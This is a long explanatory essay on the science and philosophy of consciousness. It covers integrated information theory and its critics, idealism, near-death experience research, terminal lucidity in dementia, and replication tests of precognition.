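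Kastrup therefore has to explain how one mind divides into many that can't feel each other's pain. His answer is dissociation, the process by which someone with dissociative identity disorder seems to have several personalities, called alters, with separate memories. In 2015 Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described a patient in Germany who was blind in some personality states and could see in others. The brain's usual electrical response to a changing pattern was absent only in the blind states. Kastrup takes such cases as evidence that one mind can really split.

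Cases of dissociation may show that a mind can split, although psychiatrists disagree about how to understand the disorder. They do much less to explain a split in a universal mind. Researchers could tell the German patient's states apart by recording brain activity, as a physicalist would expect. On Kastrup's view, however, there was no brain before the universal mind first divided, since brains are what the divided parts look like. He therefore needs an account of dissociation that doesn't rely on the mechanisms psychiatrists study. He also needs to explain why the divisions occur around living bodies and not around inanimate objects. Both panpsychists and idealists, then, lack a rule for which parts of the world have a mind of their own.

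### From experience to phi

IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, supplies such a rule. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, argue that neural correlates are not enough to explain why the cortex supports experience and the cerebellum does not, and that they are little help in deciding whether a premature baby or a machine is conscious. To develop a theory of which physical systems can have experience, Tononi and Koch start by asking what all experiences have in common.

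The current version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), turns each of these common features, or axioms, into a requirement on the physical system. In this theory, existing physically means having cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What the physical system needs |
|---|---|---|
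| Existence | There is an experience | Cause-effect power |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | Cause-effect power over itself |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | A specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole | Cause-effect power that is more than that of its separate parts |
| Exclusion | It has a definite content, no more and no less | A definite boundary |
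| Composition | It has parts and relations among them | Parts with causes and effects that overlap |

A small example shows how the theory measures integration. Take two on-off units, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B will be on. Now cut the connection from B to A and replace the missing signal with a coin toss. The probability of the correct outcome drops from 1 to ½, so the cut has destroyed

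log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit

of information about what happens next. Cutting the connection from A to B costs one bit too. Every way of dividing the pair loses something, so it is integrated.

Suppose instead that B copies A but A gets its signals from outside the pair. Nothing runs from B to A, so "cutting" that direction costs nothing. The theory uses the least damaging cut, so this pair scores zero. The same holds for any feedforward system, in which signals travel one way only. (The full calculation also looks at what the present state implies about the previous one, and the theory's own measure is more complicated than this one.)

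According to the theory, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest score is conscious. A further calculation describes the causes and effects of all that system's parts and how those causes and effects overlap. The resulting structure is supposed to be identical to the experience in every detail, and phi, the sum of the integration within it, is the quantity of consciousness.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), a review that Seth co-wrote, describes how IIT's supporters explain why space feels extended and time seems to flow. In a flat grid where each unit connects to its neighbours, groups of adjacent units overlap in the same pattern as regions of the visual field. In a one-way chain, the links have a direction, as time does. The supporters base their explanations on these matches, and Barrett and colleagues say that no other major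 theory accounts for either experience. This work contributes to the mapping problem even if one rejects IIT's axioms.

IIT also addresses the combination problem. According to IIT, a brain's neurons have no experiences to combine while the whole brain system has the highest score. But this makes a person's consciousness depend on what surrounds them. If surgeons linked two brains so thoroughly that the pair scored higher than either, the theory implies that one new subject would replace both people. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with the axiom that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that a thing can exist for itself and still depend on its surroundings. They treat exclusion as a reasonable assumption that introspection doesn't establish.

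### A grid that does nothing

According to IIT, the pair of copying units is conscious unless it belongs to something more integrated. Tononi, Boly and colleagues stress in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that only select physical systems can support consciousness, so IIT does not imply that every object has a mind. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless think it implies a kind of panpsychism in which conscious systems fill all of space like tiles. Nearly all of these systems would be "ontological dust", with almost no conscious content.

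*Panpsychism and dualism in the science of consciousness* (2024) argues that many theories besides IIT move towards panpsychism once they offer a universal definition of consciousness. If consciousness is feedback, for instance, a thermostat could count as conscious.

Simple systems can also score very high. In *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed his objection that, under Tononi's theory, a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than we are if it were large enough. Tononi sent him a 14-page reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". He accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious, and suggested that it might have something like the experience of empty space a person has when looking at a blank wall.

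Barrett and colleagues offer a milder defence. Phi for a grid of inactive logic gates rises without limit as the grid grows, but phi describes only a single moment. They suggest also considering how much the experience changes over time and how complex its structure is. An idle grid would score zero on change and very low on complexity, because it would experience only an unchanging empty space. This makes the result less absurd, but it means giving up the theory's official claim that phi is the quantity of consciousness.

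IIT implies that an idle grid is conscious. Perhaps this shouldn't count much against the theory, if people's intuitions about minds are as unreliable as Churchland thinks. But someone who discounts the intuition that a grid feels nothing should be equally wary of the intuition that every experience is definite and unitary, on which IIT depends.

### Nobody has measured phi

No one can currently calculate the phi of a real brain, or even of a worm's nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide them into two groups, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under the theory, the calculation also covers divisions into more groups, every smaller set of neurons, and every scale from molecules to brain regions.

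According to Barrett and colleagues, phi isn't well defined for real brains, so faster computers would not solve the problem of calculating it. The formula uses the probability of each next state given only the present one. But a neuron that has just fired is harder to fire again, so those probabilities also depend on which neurons fired earlier, and the theory gives no unique way to include that history.

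For this reason, Barrett and colleagues object to claims that experimenters have approximated phi. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how much the two answers will differ. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has no such relation to phi. It is a proxy, as a country's economic output is a proxy for how well people live, and it reflects at most two of the six axioms.

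Some researchers separate a weak version of integrated information theory (IIT) from a strong one. The weak version holds that integration and differentiation help to explain consciousness in brains. Results from the perturbational complexity index (PCI) support this claim, but workspace theorists can accept it too. The strong version holds that every experience in the universe is identical to a cause-effect structure.

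### Unfolding a brain

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues tried to show that no experiment could support the strong version. A simple circuit can illustrate the argument. After each of four signals from a light, it indicates whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. One design stores the current answer in a loop and switches it at every flash. If the signals are flash, dark, flash, flash, its answers are odd, odd, even, odd.

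Another design has four units in a row. The first processes the first signal and passes its answer to the second, which combines that answer with the second signal, and so on. Its answers are also odd, odd, even, odd, but no signal returns to a unit it has left. This row is the "unfolded" loop, and longer sequences need longer rows. According to Doerig and colleagues, IIT always gives networks with feedback a phi above zero and feedforward networks a phi of zero.

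The same can be done, in principle, for a network as complicated as a brain, though the unfolded version may need vastly more neurons. Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems that either kind of network can imitate any input-output behaviour as closely as one likes. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points to an algebraic method that gives a perfect copy. The argument then goes:

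1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that they trust because of what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside can't settle which one is conscious, because the physical basis of consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
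5. So if the feedforward system is conscious, IIT is false, and if IIT's supporters insist that it isn't, nobody can test the claim.

Stimulating the brain directly doesn't get around the argument, because Doerig and colleagues count the current as another input. They apply the argument to any theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure. One example is Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, in which a sight becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

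IIT's supporters accept the second premise. They had already said that a feedforward machine could behave exactly as a person does and feel nothing. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, argues that consciousness and cognition occur together in people but need different types of explanation, so identical behaviour does not guarantee identical experience.

They mainly dispute the fourth premise. Each of us knows without a theory that we are conscious now and were not in dreamless sleep, and scientists can look for the difference in the brain. If IIT passes enough tests on people, who can report their experiences, its supporters think we should trust it about machines, whose reports we don't know how to interpret. Astronomers similarly rely on physics tested elsewhere to describe the centres of stars.

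The fourth premise also threatens theories that Doerig and colleagues would like to keep. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a list. It broadcasts nothing to a workspace, yet its answers match those of a person who does. If researchers may not look inside, workspace theory faces the same problem as IIT.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that IIT undermines its own starting point. A person's unfolded twin would write the same papers, including the one that introduced the axioms. It would insist that its experience was unitary and definite, although according to IIT it had none. The integration that supposedly constitutes experience therefore makes no difference to what anyone says about experience, so it is unclear why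 we should trust people's statements of the axioms. Illusionists raise the same difficulty about Chalmers and his zombie twin.

This is a serious objection to building a theory on axioms, but it does not make all of IIT untestable. Its supporters make predictions about where and when activity should occur in human brains, and the Cogitate experiment went against one of them. The claim that feedback is necessary is harder to test. All human brains have feedback, so data from humans can't show whether experience needs the feedback itself or only the functions it happens to serve in us. Levine's example of aliens with D-valves raised the same puzzle about pain.

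*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) treats the problem more generally. Researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience they infer from reports. If someone can change the inner workings without changing the reports, the predicted experience will no longer match the inferred one, and the theory will fail. But if the inner workings and the reports can never vary separately, the theory can't fail at all. A testable theory therefore needs the two to be partly but not perfectly connected.

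### The letter and the word "pseudoscience"

In June 2023 Cogitate presented its first results on a theatre stage in New York, at the event where Koch settled his bet. A slide showed successful predictions in green and failed ones in red, and IIT had the most green. According to Snaprud's *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, the neuroscientist Megan Peters thought the evening resembled a horse race. She also thought the experiments had never put IIT's central claims at risk, and she was angry when journalists called the theory "leading".

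That September, Peters, Hakwan Lau and others published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Its 124 signatories included Daniel Dennett. Lau, who has his own theory, had already given the Cogitate paper a negative review for *Nature*. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that the signatories mainly objected that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT, and that IIT implied that even plants might be slightly conscious.

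Calling IIT pseudoscience provoked a fierce reaction. Chalmers, who doesn't support IIT, wrote that the word was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Lau, who was then working in Japan, found the comparison offensive. Seth called the label inflammatory in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, and Koch said there that IIT, being a theory, "may be empirically wrong". Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's who has also criticised IIT, defended it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He feared a "consciousness winter", in which outsiders would use the letter to argue against studying consciousness at all. Something similar happened a few weeks later, when an examiner's first question to one of Liad Mudrik's doctoral students was why they were discussing consciousness,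 given that it was pseudoscience.

The signatories voted to keep the word and set out their case more fully in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied there that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new version was an attempt at damage control. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge in the same journal, in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, and looked for lessons for the field from the quarrel. By then Lau had decided to leave consciousness research. He told Mudrik that the field was doomed and that he no longer wanted to train young people for it.

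The signatories reasonably complained about the publicity. "Most green boxes" was a poor summary of an experiment in which both theories failed important tests, and the psychologist Joel Snyder is right that other theories could have produced the same predictions. But these problems don't make IIT a pseudoscience. Its supporters agreed in advance on results that would count against it, and some of those results occurred. Its implication about plants is strange, but strange implications are common in good physics. The fairest criticism is that strong IIT makes a claim about the whole universe based on evidence about human brains, and critics can make that point without accusing anyone of pretending to do science.

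### Koch changes his mind

In 1992 Koch wanted to set aside subjective feelings for the time being and study visual awareness. In April 2026 he told a symposium in Porto that scientists should reconsider idealism and panpsychism. The announcement of the talk, Bial Foundation's *Consciousness* (2026), gives as reasons that nobody has reduced experience to physical mechanisms, that modern physics makes it difficult to say what is real, and that some extraordinary experiences, such as mystical and near-death experiences, still resist a strictly scientific explanation.

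Koch accepts that injuries, anaesthetics and electric currents can alter or abolish awareness. He told ScienceAlert that the brain might still shape or filter consciousness instead of producing it. In an unpublished essay shared with the site, he describes sitting alone on a beach several years ago when the boundary between himself and the world dissolved. He calls this "the most meaningful" experience of his life and says it gave him a view of "Mind-at-Large". It led him to re-examine his assumptions, though he does not present it as scientific evidence.

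Koch is right not to present the experience as evidence. If the brain constructs our sense of where the self ends, it will sometimes fail to do so, and the person will probably feel at one with everything. A physicalist should expect such experiences about as much as an idealist does, so having one does little to favour either view. His argument from physics is that physicists have had to rethink reality before, though he doesn't claim that quantum theory explains consciousness. But physicists did so because measurements contradicted their old theories, and no measurement of that kind has yet forced anyone towards idealism.

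Koch's move toward idealism may also be a smaller change than it seems. He has supported IIT for years, and the 2022 statement of the theory already calls experience "immediate and irrefutable" and physical existence "an explanatory construct". Someone who takes this literally is close to idealism. But idealism lacks a list of results that would count against it, which IIT has to some extent. Koch himself calls analytic idealism a metaphysical framework and says that the most important task is to turn such insights into "empirically testable hypotheses".

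### Should untestable theories wait?

Goff thinks that asking for such tests misunderstands the problem. He argues in Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry* that scientists can find out which brain activity goes with consciousness but cannot discover by experiment why it does. Scientists theorise about things they can't see, such as fundamental particles, to explain things they can see, but only the person who has a conscious experience can observe it. So Goff wants neuroscientists to study the brain and philosophers to answer the "why" question.

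Pigliucci replies that a science can't rest on untestable claims. He expects the hard problem to disappear once neuroscientists have solved the easy ones. Coyne approvingly quotes Churchland's advice to "learn the science, do the science, and see what happens".

This is hard to fault as advice about research. A panpsychist like Goff would run the same experiments as everyone else, so neuroscientists lose nothing by postponing the question of whether electrons have experiences. But the rule also applies to physicalists, whose claim that pain is identical to a brain process is no easier to test. Physicalists can appeal to simplicity, but so does Goff, and philosophers will have to argue about who has the better case.

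In the same article, Goff makes a claim that could be tested. He asks why natural selection, which acts only on behaviour, should have produced consciousness when an unconscious mechanism could have produced the same behaviour. (A physicalist who thinks being conscious just is having the right mechanism would deny that an unconscious one could do this.) Goff suggests that conscious organisms behave in ways that physics and chemistry alone could not produce. If he is right, the neural processes that go with consciousness would have effects that nobody could predict from their chemistry, even in principle, and neuroscientists could look for those effects.

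This proposal fits badly with his earlier reply to Hossenfelder, which depended on there being nothing extra for physicists to find. There is also physiological evidence against minds interfering with neurons, although Goff is right that nobody has traced in detail how cells carry out the brain's larger functions. For a brain-first researcher, it is still the more useful proposal because recordings from enough neurons could one day disprove it.

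## Near-death reports, terminal lucidity and tests of the paranormal

Nobody can yet make the recordings needed to test Goff's proposal, but hospital staff can already check reports of awareness during cardiac arrest. Some survivors say they were fully aware, or even watched the doctors from near the ceiling, while their brains had apparently stopped working. If any of them are right, consciousness doesn't always need a working brain. That would also be a problem for Chalmers's property dualism, since his laws tie experience to what a physical system is doing. It would be good evidence for the filter hypothesis. Koch cites near-death experiences among his reasons for reconsidering idealism.

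This argument requires evidence that a patient's brain had stopped and that the experience happened during that time. Doctors can sometimes show that the brain had stopped, but it is much harder to show when the experience happened, because survivors describe it only after their brains have recovered.

### What survivors remember

The climber Albert Heim wrote about near-death experiences in 1892, after a fall in the Alps, and Raymond Moody made them famous in 1975 with a book based on more than 150 accounts. People typically describe a bright light, a tunnel, deep peace and a sense of leaving the body. *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% to 23% of cardiac arrest survivors have had one, compared with 15% of people after a long stay in intensive care and 3% after a traumatic brain injury.

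Very similar experiences seem to be about as common among people in no physical danger, such as those who faint or take certain drugs. Their brains are still active, so seeing a tunnel and a bright light doesn't by itself show that someone's brain had stopped. The most important cases are those in which the patient's heart stopped and the patient later described something that happened in the room.

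### Pictures facing the ceiling

In 2001 the cardiologist Pim van Lommel and his colleagues published a study of 344 patients resuscitated in ten Dutch hospitals. The paper includes a nurse's story about removing the dentures of a man who had arrived in a coma and putting them in a trolley drawer. About a week later, the man recognised the nurse and said where the dentures were. The story is striking, but this was not a planned test, and the man may have heard or felt more during the resuscitation than the staff supposed.

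Van Lommel argued that lack of oxygen can't fully explain near-death experiences, because all these patients had been short of oxygen and only 18% reported one. That is a fair objection to the simplest physiological theory, but the low figure is just as hard to explain if consciousness carries on without the brain, since we would then expect far more reports. Both sides can reply that most people forget. *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest*, a review of the research, notes that the patients who reported experiences were more often under 60 (52% against 34%), but warns that such studies have been too small and too open to bias to establish who has them.

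Sam Parnia, a resuscitation specialist, designed a better test called AWARE. According to the Society for Psychical Research, 15 hospitals in the UK, the US and Austria each put up 50 to 100 high shelves in places where staff were likely to resuscitate people. Each shelf held a picture facing upwards, so that only someone looking down from near the ceiling could see it.

*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) describes the second study, AWARE II. While patients were being resuscitated, staff at 25 hospitals used a computer to display a picture and headphones to play sounds. They also recorded electrical activity and oxygen levels in the patients' brains.

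| | Van Lommel (2001) | AWARE (2014) | AWARE II (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recorded | Survivors only | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors | 344 | 330 | 53 |
| Interviewed | 344 | 140, of whom 101 had a full interview | 28 |
| Near-death experiences | 62 (18%) | 9 (9% of full interviews) | 6 (21%) |
| Identified a hidden picture | Not tested | Nobody | Nobody |

In AWARE, two people remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, but neither had been in a room with a shelf holding a hidden picture, so the pictures couldn't test their reports. One of them, a 57-year-old man, gave a description of the staff that matched the records. He also remembered an automated voice giving instructions twice, which suggested that he had been aware for up to three minutes. This is the best case in the study, but chest compressions push some blood to the brain, and hearing the voice doesn't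 show that he was out of his body.

In AWARE II, 11 of the 28 people interviewed had memories suggesting they had been conscious. Some remembered dreams, or regaining consciousness during or after the resuscitation. One person identified the sound, although nobody explicitly remembered hearing it. With only 28 people, it is hard to rule out a lucky guess.

These results are weak evidence against perception from outside the body, because so few patients could provide any evidence. In AWARE II, researchers could interview only 28 of 567 patients (about 5%). If 2% of those interviewed remember watching, as in AWARE, researchers can expect about one useful case in every 1,000 cardiac arrests (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). Ten cases would take about 10,000 arrests, with a picture in the right place every time. But the studies don't support such perception either. Although even one correct description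 of a hidden picture would have been remarkable, no patient has given one under conditions that ruled out a leak.

### Working out when it happened

When the heart stops, people lose consciousness within seconds. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, a critique of one explanation of these experiences, says that the electrical activity doctors record from the scalp disappears within about 20 seconds. Someone who remembers a long, detailed experience may therefore seem to have had it while the recording was flat.

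But the experience could have happened in the seconds before the recording went flat, or during the minutes or hours when the brain was recovering. How long it felt doesn't show when it happened, because people misjudge time in dreams too. People may also fill in a memory afterwards from what they know about hospitals, and *What happens in the brain when we die?* points out that AWARE did not exclude this.

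The case of Pam Reynolds, an American musician, shows how much the timing matters. In 1991 surgeons cooled her body, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her brain to repair a swollen artery. She later described the saw they had used on her skull and a remark about the size of her blood vessels. Both descriptions were fairly accurate, but both events came before the surgeons stopped her circulation, when she was under anaesthetic but her brain still had a blood supply. She remembered much more, including meeting dead relatives, but nothing in that part of her account indicates when she experienced it.

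A flat recording doesn't prove that the whole brain has stopped, either, because electrodes on the scalp can miss activity in small or deep areas. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what patients remember, notes that after a cardiac arrest some parts of the brain may have no blood flow while others have a little, or even more than usual. In AWARE II, brain rhythms compatible with consciousness sometimes returned as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, despite very low oxygen. Parnia's group suggested that this activity might be a marker of lucid experiences. But Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who has studied near-death experiences for decades, and others objected that the patients who showed this activity weren't the ones who reported the experiences.

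When surgeons deliberately stop a patient's circulation, researchers know the timing in advance and can have their equipment ready. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* is a feasibility study of this approach. If a patient described something that had appeared only while the circulation was stopped, researchers would know when the experience happened. But these patients are under anaesthetic, which usually prevents both experience and memory, so researchers could conclude little if no patient gave such a description.

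### A burst of activity in dying brains

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and her colleagues stopped the hearts of nine rats while recording their brain activity. Within about 30 seconds, all nine showed a burst of fast, well-coordinated gamma activity, in some respects stronger than when they were awake. If the same happens in people, a dying brain might briefly be able to support a vivid experience.

Greyson replied that if the burst causes near-death experiences, nearly all survivors should have one. Borjigin answered that people vary more than laboratory rats and that many may have the experience but forget it. Greyson also asked why doctors had not already seen such bursts in patients, and Borjigin suggested that their methods were not sensitive enough.

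Borjigin's group later found something similar in people. Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, re-examined recordings from four comatose patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support with the families' agreement. In two of them, gamma activity rose within seconds after the ventilator was removed, by 2 to 391 times in the areas measured. It also became more coordinated in the region at the back of the brain that Koch calls the hot zone.

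Both patients had a history of seizures, and gamma activity can be a sign of epilepsy. The researchers found no seizures in the last hours of the recordings, but couldn't rule out one deep in the brain. Movement had probably exaggerated the rise in one patient and muscle activity in the other, though neither seemed to explain all of it. The surge began while the patients' hearts were still beating, so it does not show that a brain can become active after blood flow has stopped.

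Neither patient survived, so nobody can know whether either experienced anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the surge might be a harmful process unrelated to consciousness. Michael Pitts's experiments on seeing without reporting also suggest that gamma activity is a poor sign of experience.

*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (2022) reports a recording from another dying patient, but it provides even weaker evidence. Gamma activity made up a larger share of the total after the patient's heart stopped, but a published commentary pointed out that the amount of gamma had fallen, though less than other activity. The patient also had a brain injury and had received several drugs that affect the brain.

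The recordings undermine the assumption that activity in a dying brain just gradually declines. Anyone who cites a near-death experience as evidence against physicalism now has to rule out a late burst of brain activity as the cause. Physicalists have found a possible cause of these experiences but haven't linked it to anyone's report.

### NEPTUNE and its critics

Martial and colleagues combine many such findings in a model they call NEPTUNE. It concentrates on cardiac arrest. As blood flow fails, oxygen and glucose run short and carbon dioxide makes the brain more acidic. Neurons lose the energy they need to run the pumps in their membranes, which makes them easier to fire, and they release large amounts of chemical messengers. The brain also becomes worse at clearing some of these messengers away. Martial's group suggests that different messengers produce different parts of the experience:

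| Part of the experience | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Deep peace | Serotonin acting on one type of receptor (5-HT1A), with endorphins and GABA |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin acting on another type (5-HT2A), with dopamine |
| A feeling that it was more real than ordinary life | Dopamine |
| A lasting, detailed memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate |

Researchers who favour a neural explanation of near-death experiences link the sense of leaving the body to the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain where electrical stimulation has made patients feel something similar. They also think some people are more prone to near-death experiences, such as those who easily feel detached from themselves or whose dreams tend to intrude on waking. The experiences may have evolved from the way some animals play dead when they can't fight or run.

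The evidence for the model's steps is uneven. In suffocating rats, brain serotonin at first rises to 100 or 200 times its usual level. The psychedelic drug DMT, which acts on 5-HT2A receptors, gives healthy volunteers experiences much like near-death ones. But nobody has measured these chemicals in a person who went on to report a near-death experience, and Martial and colleagues call the model theoretical. They don't know which combination of processes is enough to cause an experience, and they leave open whether it comes before, during or after the arrest. They cite rodent studies suggesting that it may be most likely during the slow recovery after resuscitation.

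UVA School of Medicine's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* (2026) reports a critique by Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova, who study these experiences at the University of Virginia. They praise the attempt but argue that NEPTUNE does not explain many of the most puzzling features. Greyson listed several in a 2010 paper: people think more clearly than usual while their brains are impaired, perceive real events from outside their bodies, and meet people they did not know had died.

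The claim about clear thinking is the easiest to answer, because people can feel lucid without thinking clearly, and nobody has given patients problems to solve during a cardiac arrest. The other two claims would be very hard to explain with any model of the brain if they were well established. But they rest on accounts people gave afterwards, and the hospital studies designed to check perception from outside the body have not confirmed it.

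Greyson and Pehlivanova have a better case against NEPTUNE's deliberate omissions. Martial and colleagues did not discuss dualist theories, partly for lack of evidence and partly because it is "a fundamental tenet of neuroscience" that experience arises from the brain. These are reasonable grounds for choosing what to model, but the tenet can't be an argument against Greyson, because he disputes it. Martial and colleagues also admit that stimulating the brain has not fully reproduced the experience of leaving the body, and that the model doesn't cover precognition, the sense of having seen the future.

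According to Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience*, Martial has recently completed the first electrical recordings of patients during near-death experiences. Such recordings would be very useful if they could show when an experience took place, but for that researchers would still need to match something in the patient's story to a moment on the recording.

### Clarity late in dementia

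People with severe dementia sometimes become clear-headed briefly after months or years of hardly speaking. Doctors call this terminal lucidity when it happens shortly before death. Peterson, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?*, treat it as one kind of paradoxical lucidity, the unexpected return of communication in someone who seemed to have lost it for good. Supporters of the filter hypothesis find terminal lucidity encouraging because a badly damaged brain appears to let an intact mind through.

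One famous case is Anna Katharina Ehmer, a severely disabled woman in a German institution who was said never to have spoken a word. Two of the men in charge there claimed that she sang for half an hour before she died in 1922. Nobody recorded the singing, and both men wrote about it years later.

Old case reports probably overstate how closely lucidity is tied to death, because doctors were probably more likely to write up a patient who spoke and then died than one who had a lucid episode and lived on. *Lucidity*, a review, counts fewer than 70 reports and general statements from before 1975, and says that 41 of 49 cases (84%) occurred in the last week of life. In *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 538 people who cared for a relative with dementia. More than half had seen at least one lucid episode,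 but only 10% of the episodes came within seven days of death. Most episodes lasted less than half an hour.

Researchers have since followed patients as episodes occurred, rather than relying on old memories. Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, asked caregivers to keep a log. The caregivers reported 267 episodes in 93 of 151 patients. This suggests that lucidity is fairly common, but the figures may overstate how common, because only 151 of 1,405 eligible patients took part and families who had already seen an episode may have been keener to join. The study also relied on caregivers' judgement of what counted as clarity. Gilmore-Bykovskyi and Eldadah (2022), in *LUCIDITY IN DEMENTIA*, describe other studies funded by the US National Institute on Aging, including one that uses audio and video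 to observe patients.

If these studies confirm that the episodes are real, they would show that dementia blocks some abilities without destroying them, and that these abilities can come back. This would matter a great deal to families and perhaps to doctors looking for treatments. It would not show that the mind can work without the brain. When a woman suddenly recognises her daughter and talks to her, the parts of her brain that control speech must be working. The filter hypothesis would get more support if a patient regained an ability after a scan had shown that the tissue it depends on was gone, and if doctors could rule out that another part of the brain had taken over.

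### Guessing which curtain

Precognition is easier to test than a near-death experience, because experimenters can repeat the test thousands of times with healthy people. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense the future to some extent. In his first experiment, they guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer then chose the correct side at random. When the picture was erotic, the students were right in 53.07% of 1,560 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Chance would produce a result that good in roughly one of every hundred experiments of this size.

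Sceptics suspected that researchers had tried several analyses or left failed experiments unpublished, without meaning to cheat. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to resolve the dispute with the Transparent Psi Project. They asked 29 experts, 15 who believed Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not, to agree on a design before anyone collected data. Ten laboratories then ran the experiment. The software sent every guess straight to a public website, so nobody could quietly drop unfavourable ones, and outside auditors checked the work.

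The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses on the erotic trials and got about 18,880 (49.89%) right. Random guessing would give about 18,918 correct answers, give or take 100 or so, and Bem's success rate would give about 20,080. The experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, though it could easily have missed one of 50.2%.

Some parapsychologists think a sceptical experimenter can suppress the effect. Most site leaders were sceptics, with a median score of 1.5 out of 36 on a scale of belief in the paranormal. But the panel had discussed this possibility and still approved the design, and the Padua site's leader scored 23. An effect that appears only when believers are in charge would also be very hard to distinguish from bias.

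This was one test of one kind of precognition, so it doesn't refute every claim in parapsychology, but it does remove one of the field's more impressive results. Even a success wouldn't have clearly shown what minds are, since unknown physics might have explained it, and property dualists and idealists have no particular reason to expect precognition.

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* reports three more attempts, with 26,483 participants in all. In the first, people guessed right 49.48% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers set up a second study to check this odd result and found it again, at 49.65%. In the third and largest, with 217,800 guesses, the rate was 50.07% and the effect disappeared. The researchers consider three explanations for the effect, which are a psychic ability that defies known physics,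 a fault in the method, and a statistical fluke. A fluke is much more likely, because a real ability to guess wrong should not have vanished when more people took the test.

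## Objections to the brain-first approach that do not rely on a non-physical mind

Someone who doubts that minds can exist without brains can still reject the brain-first approach. Some of its critics are physicalists, and others think the debate between physicalists and dualists is a distraction. These critics object to how neuroscientists describe their findings, where they look for experience, how they measure it, and what they mean by calling it physical.

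### Can a brain see anything?

Crick wrote in 1994 that what you see is "what your brain believes is there". In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that sentences like this make no sense, because it is a person who believes things, not a brain. *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) compares this with an aeroplane, which flies although its engines don't. Bennett and Hacker call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They think neuroscientists have rejected Descartes's soul but now describe the brain much as he described the soul.

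The trouble can't simply be that a brain is only part of a person, because a hand is too, and a hand can hurt. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, therefore restates the argument roughly like this:

1. It makes sense to say that something sees or thinks only if it could meet the criteria for seeing or thinking.
2. Those criteria are ways of behaving that are human or similar to human behaviour.
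3. Brains and their parts can't behave in those ways.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a brain sees or thinks.

John Searle objected that this argument confuses how we tell that someone is in pain with what pain is, since a person can be in pain and hide it. Bennett and Hacker agree that people can hide pain, but say that the word "pain" still applies only to creatures that could show it. However, we can apply a word to things we could not have learned it from. We learn "hot" by touching things like stoves, yet it makes sense to say that the centre of the sun is hot, because it has enough in common with a stove. So whether "pain" can apply to a brain depends on whether a brain has enough in common with a person.

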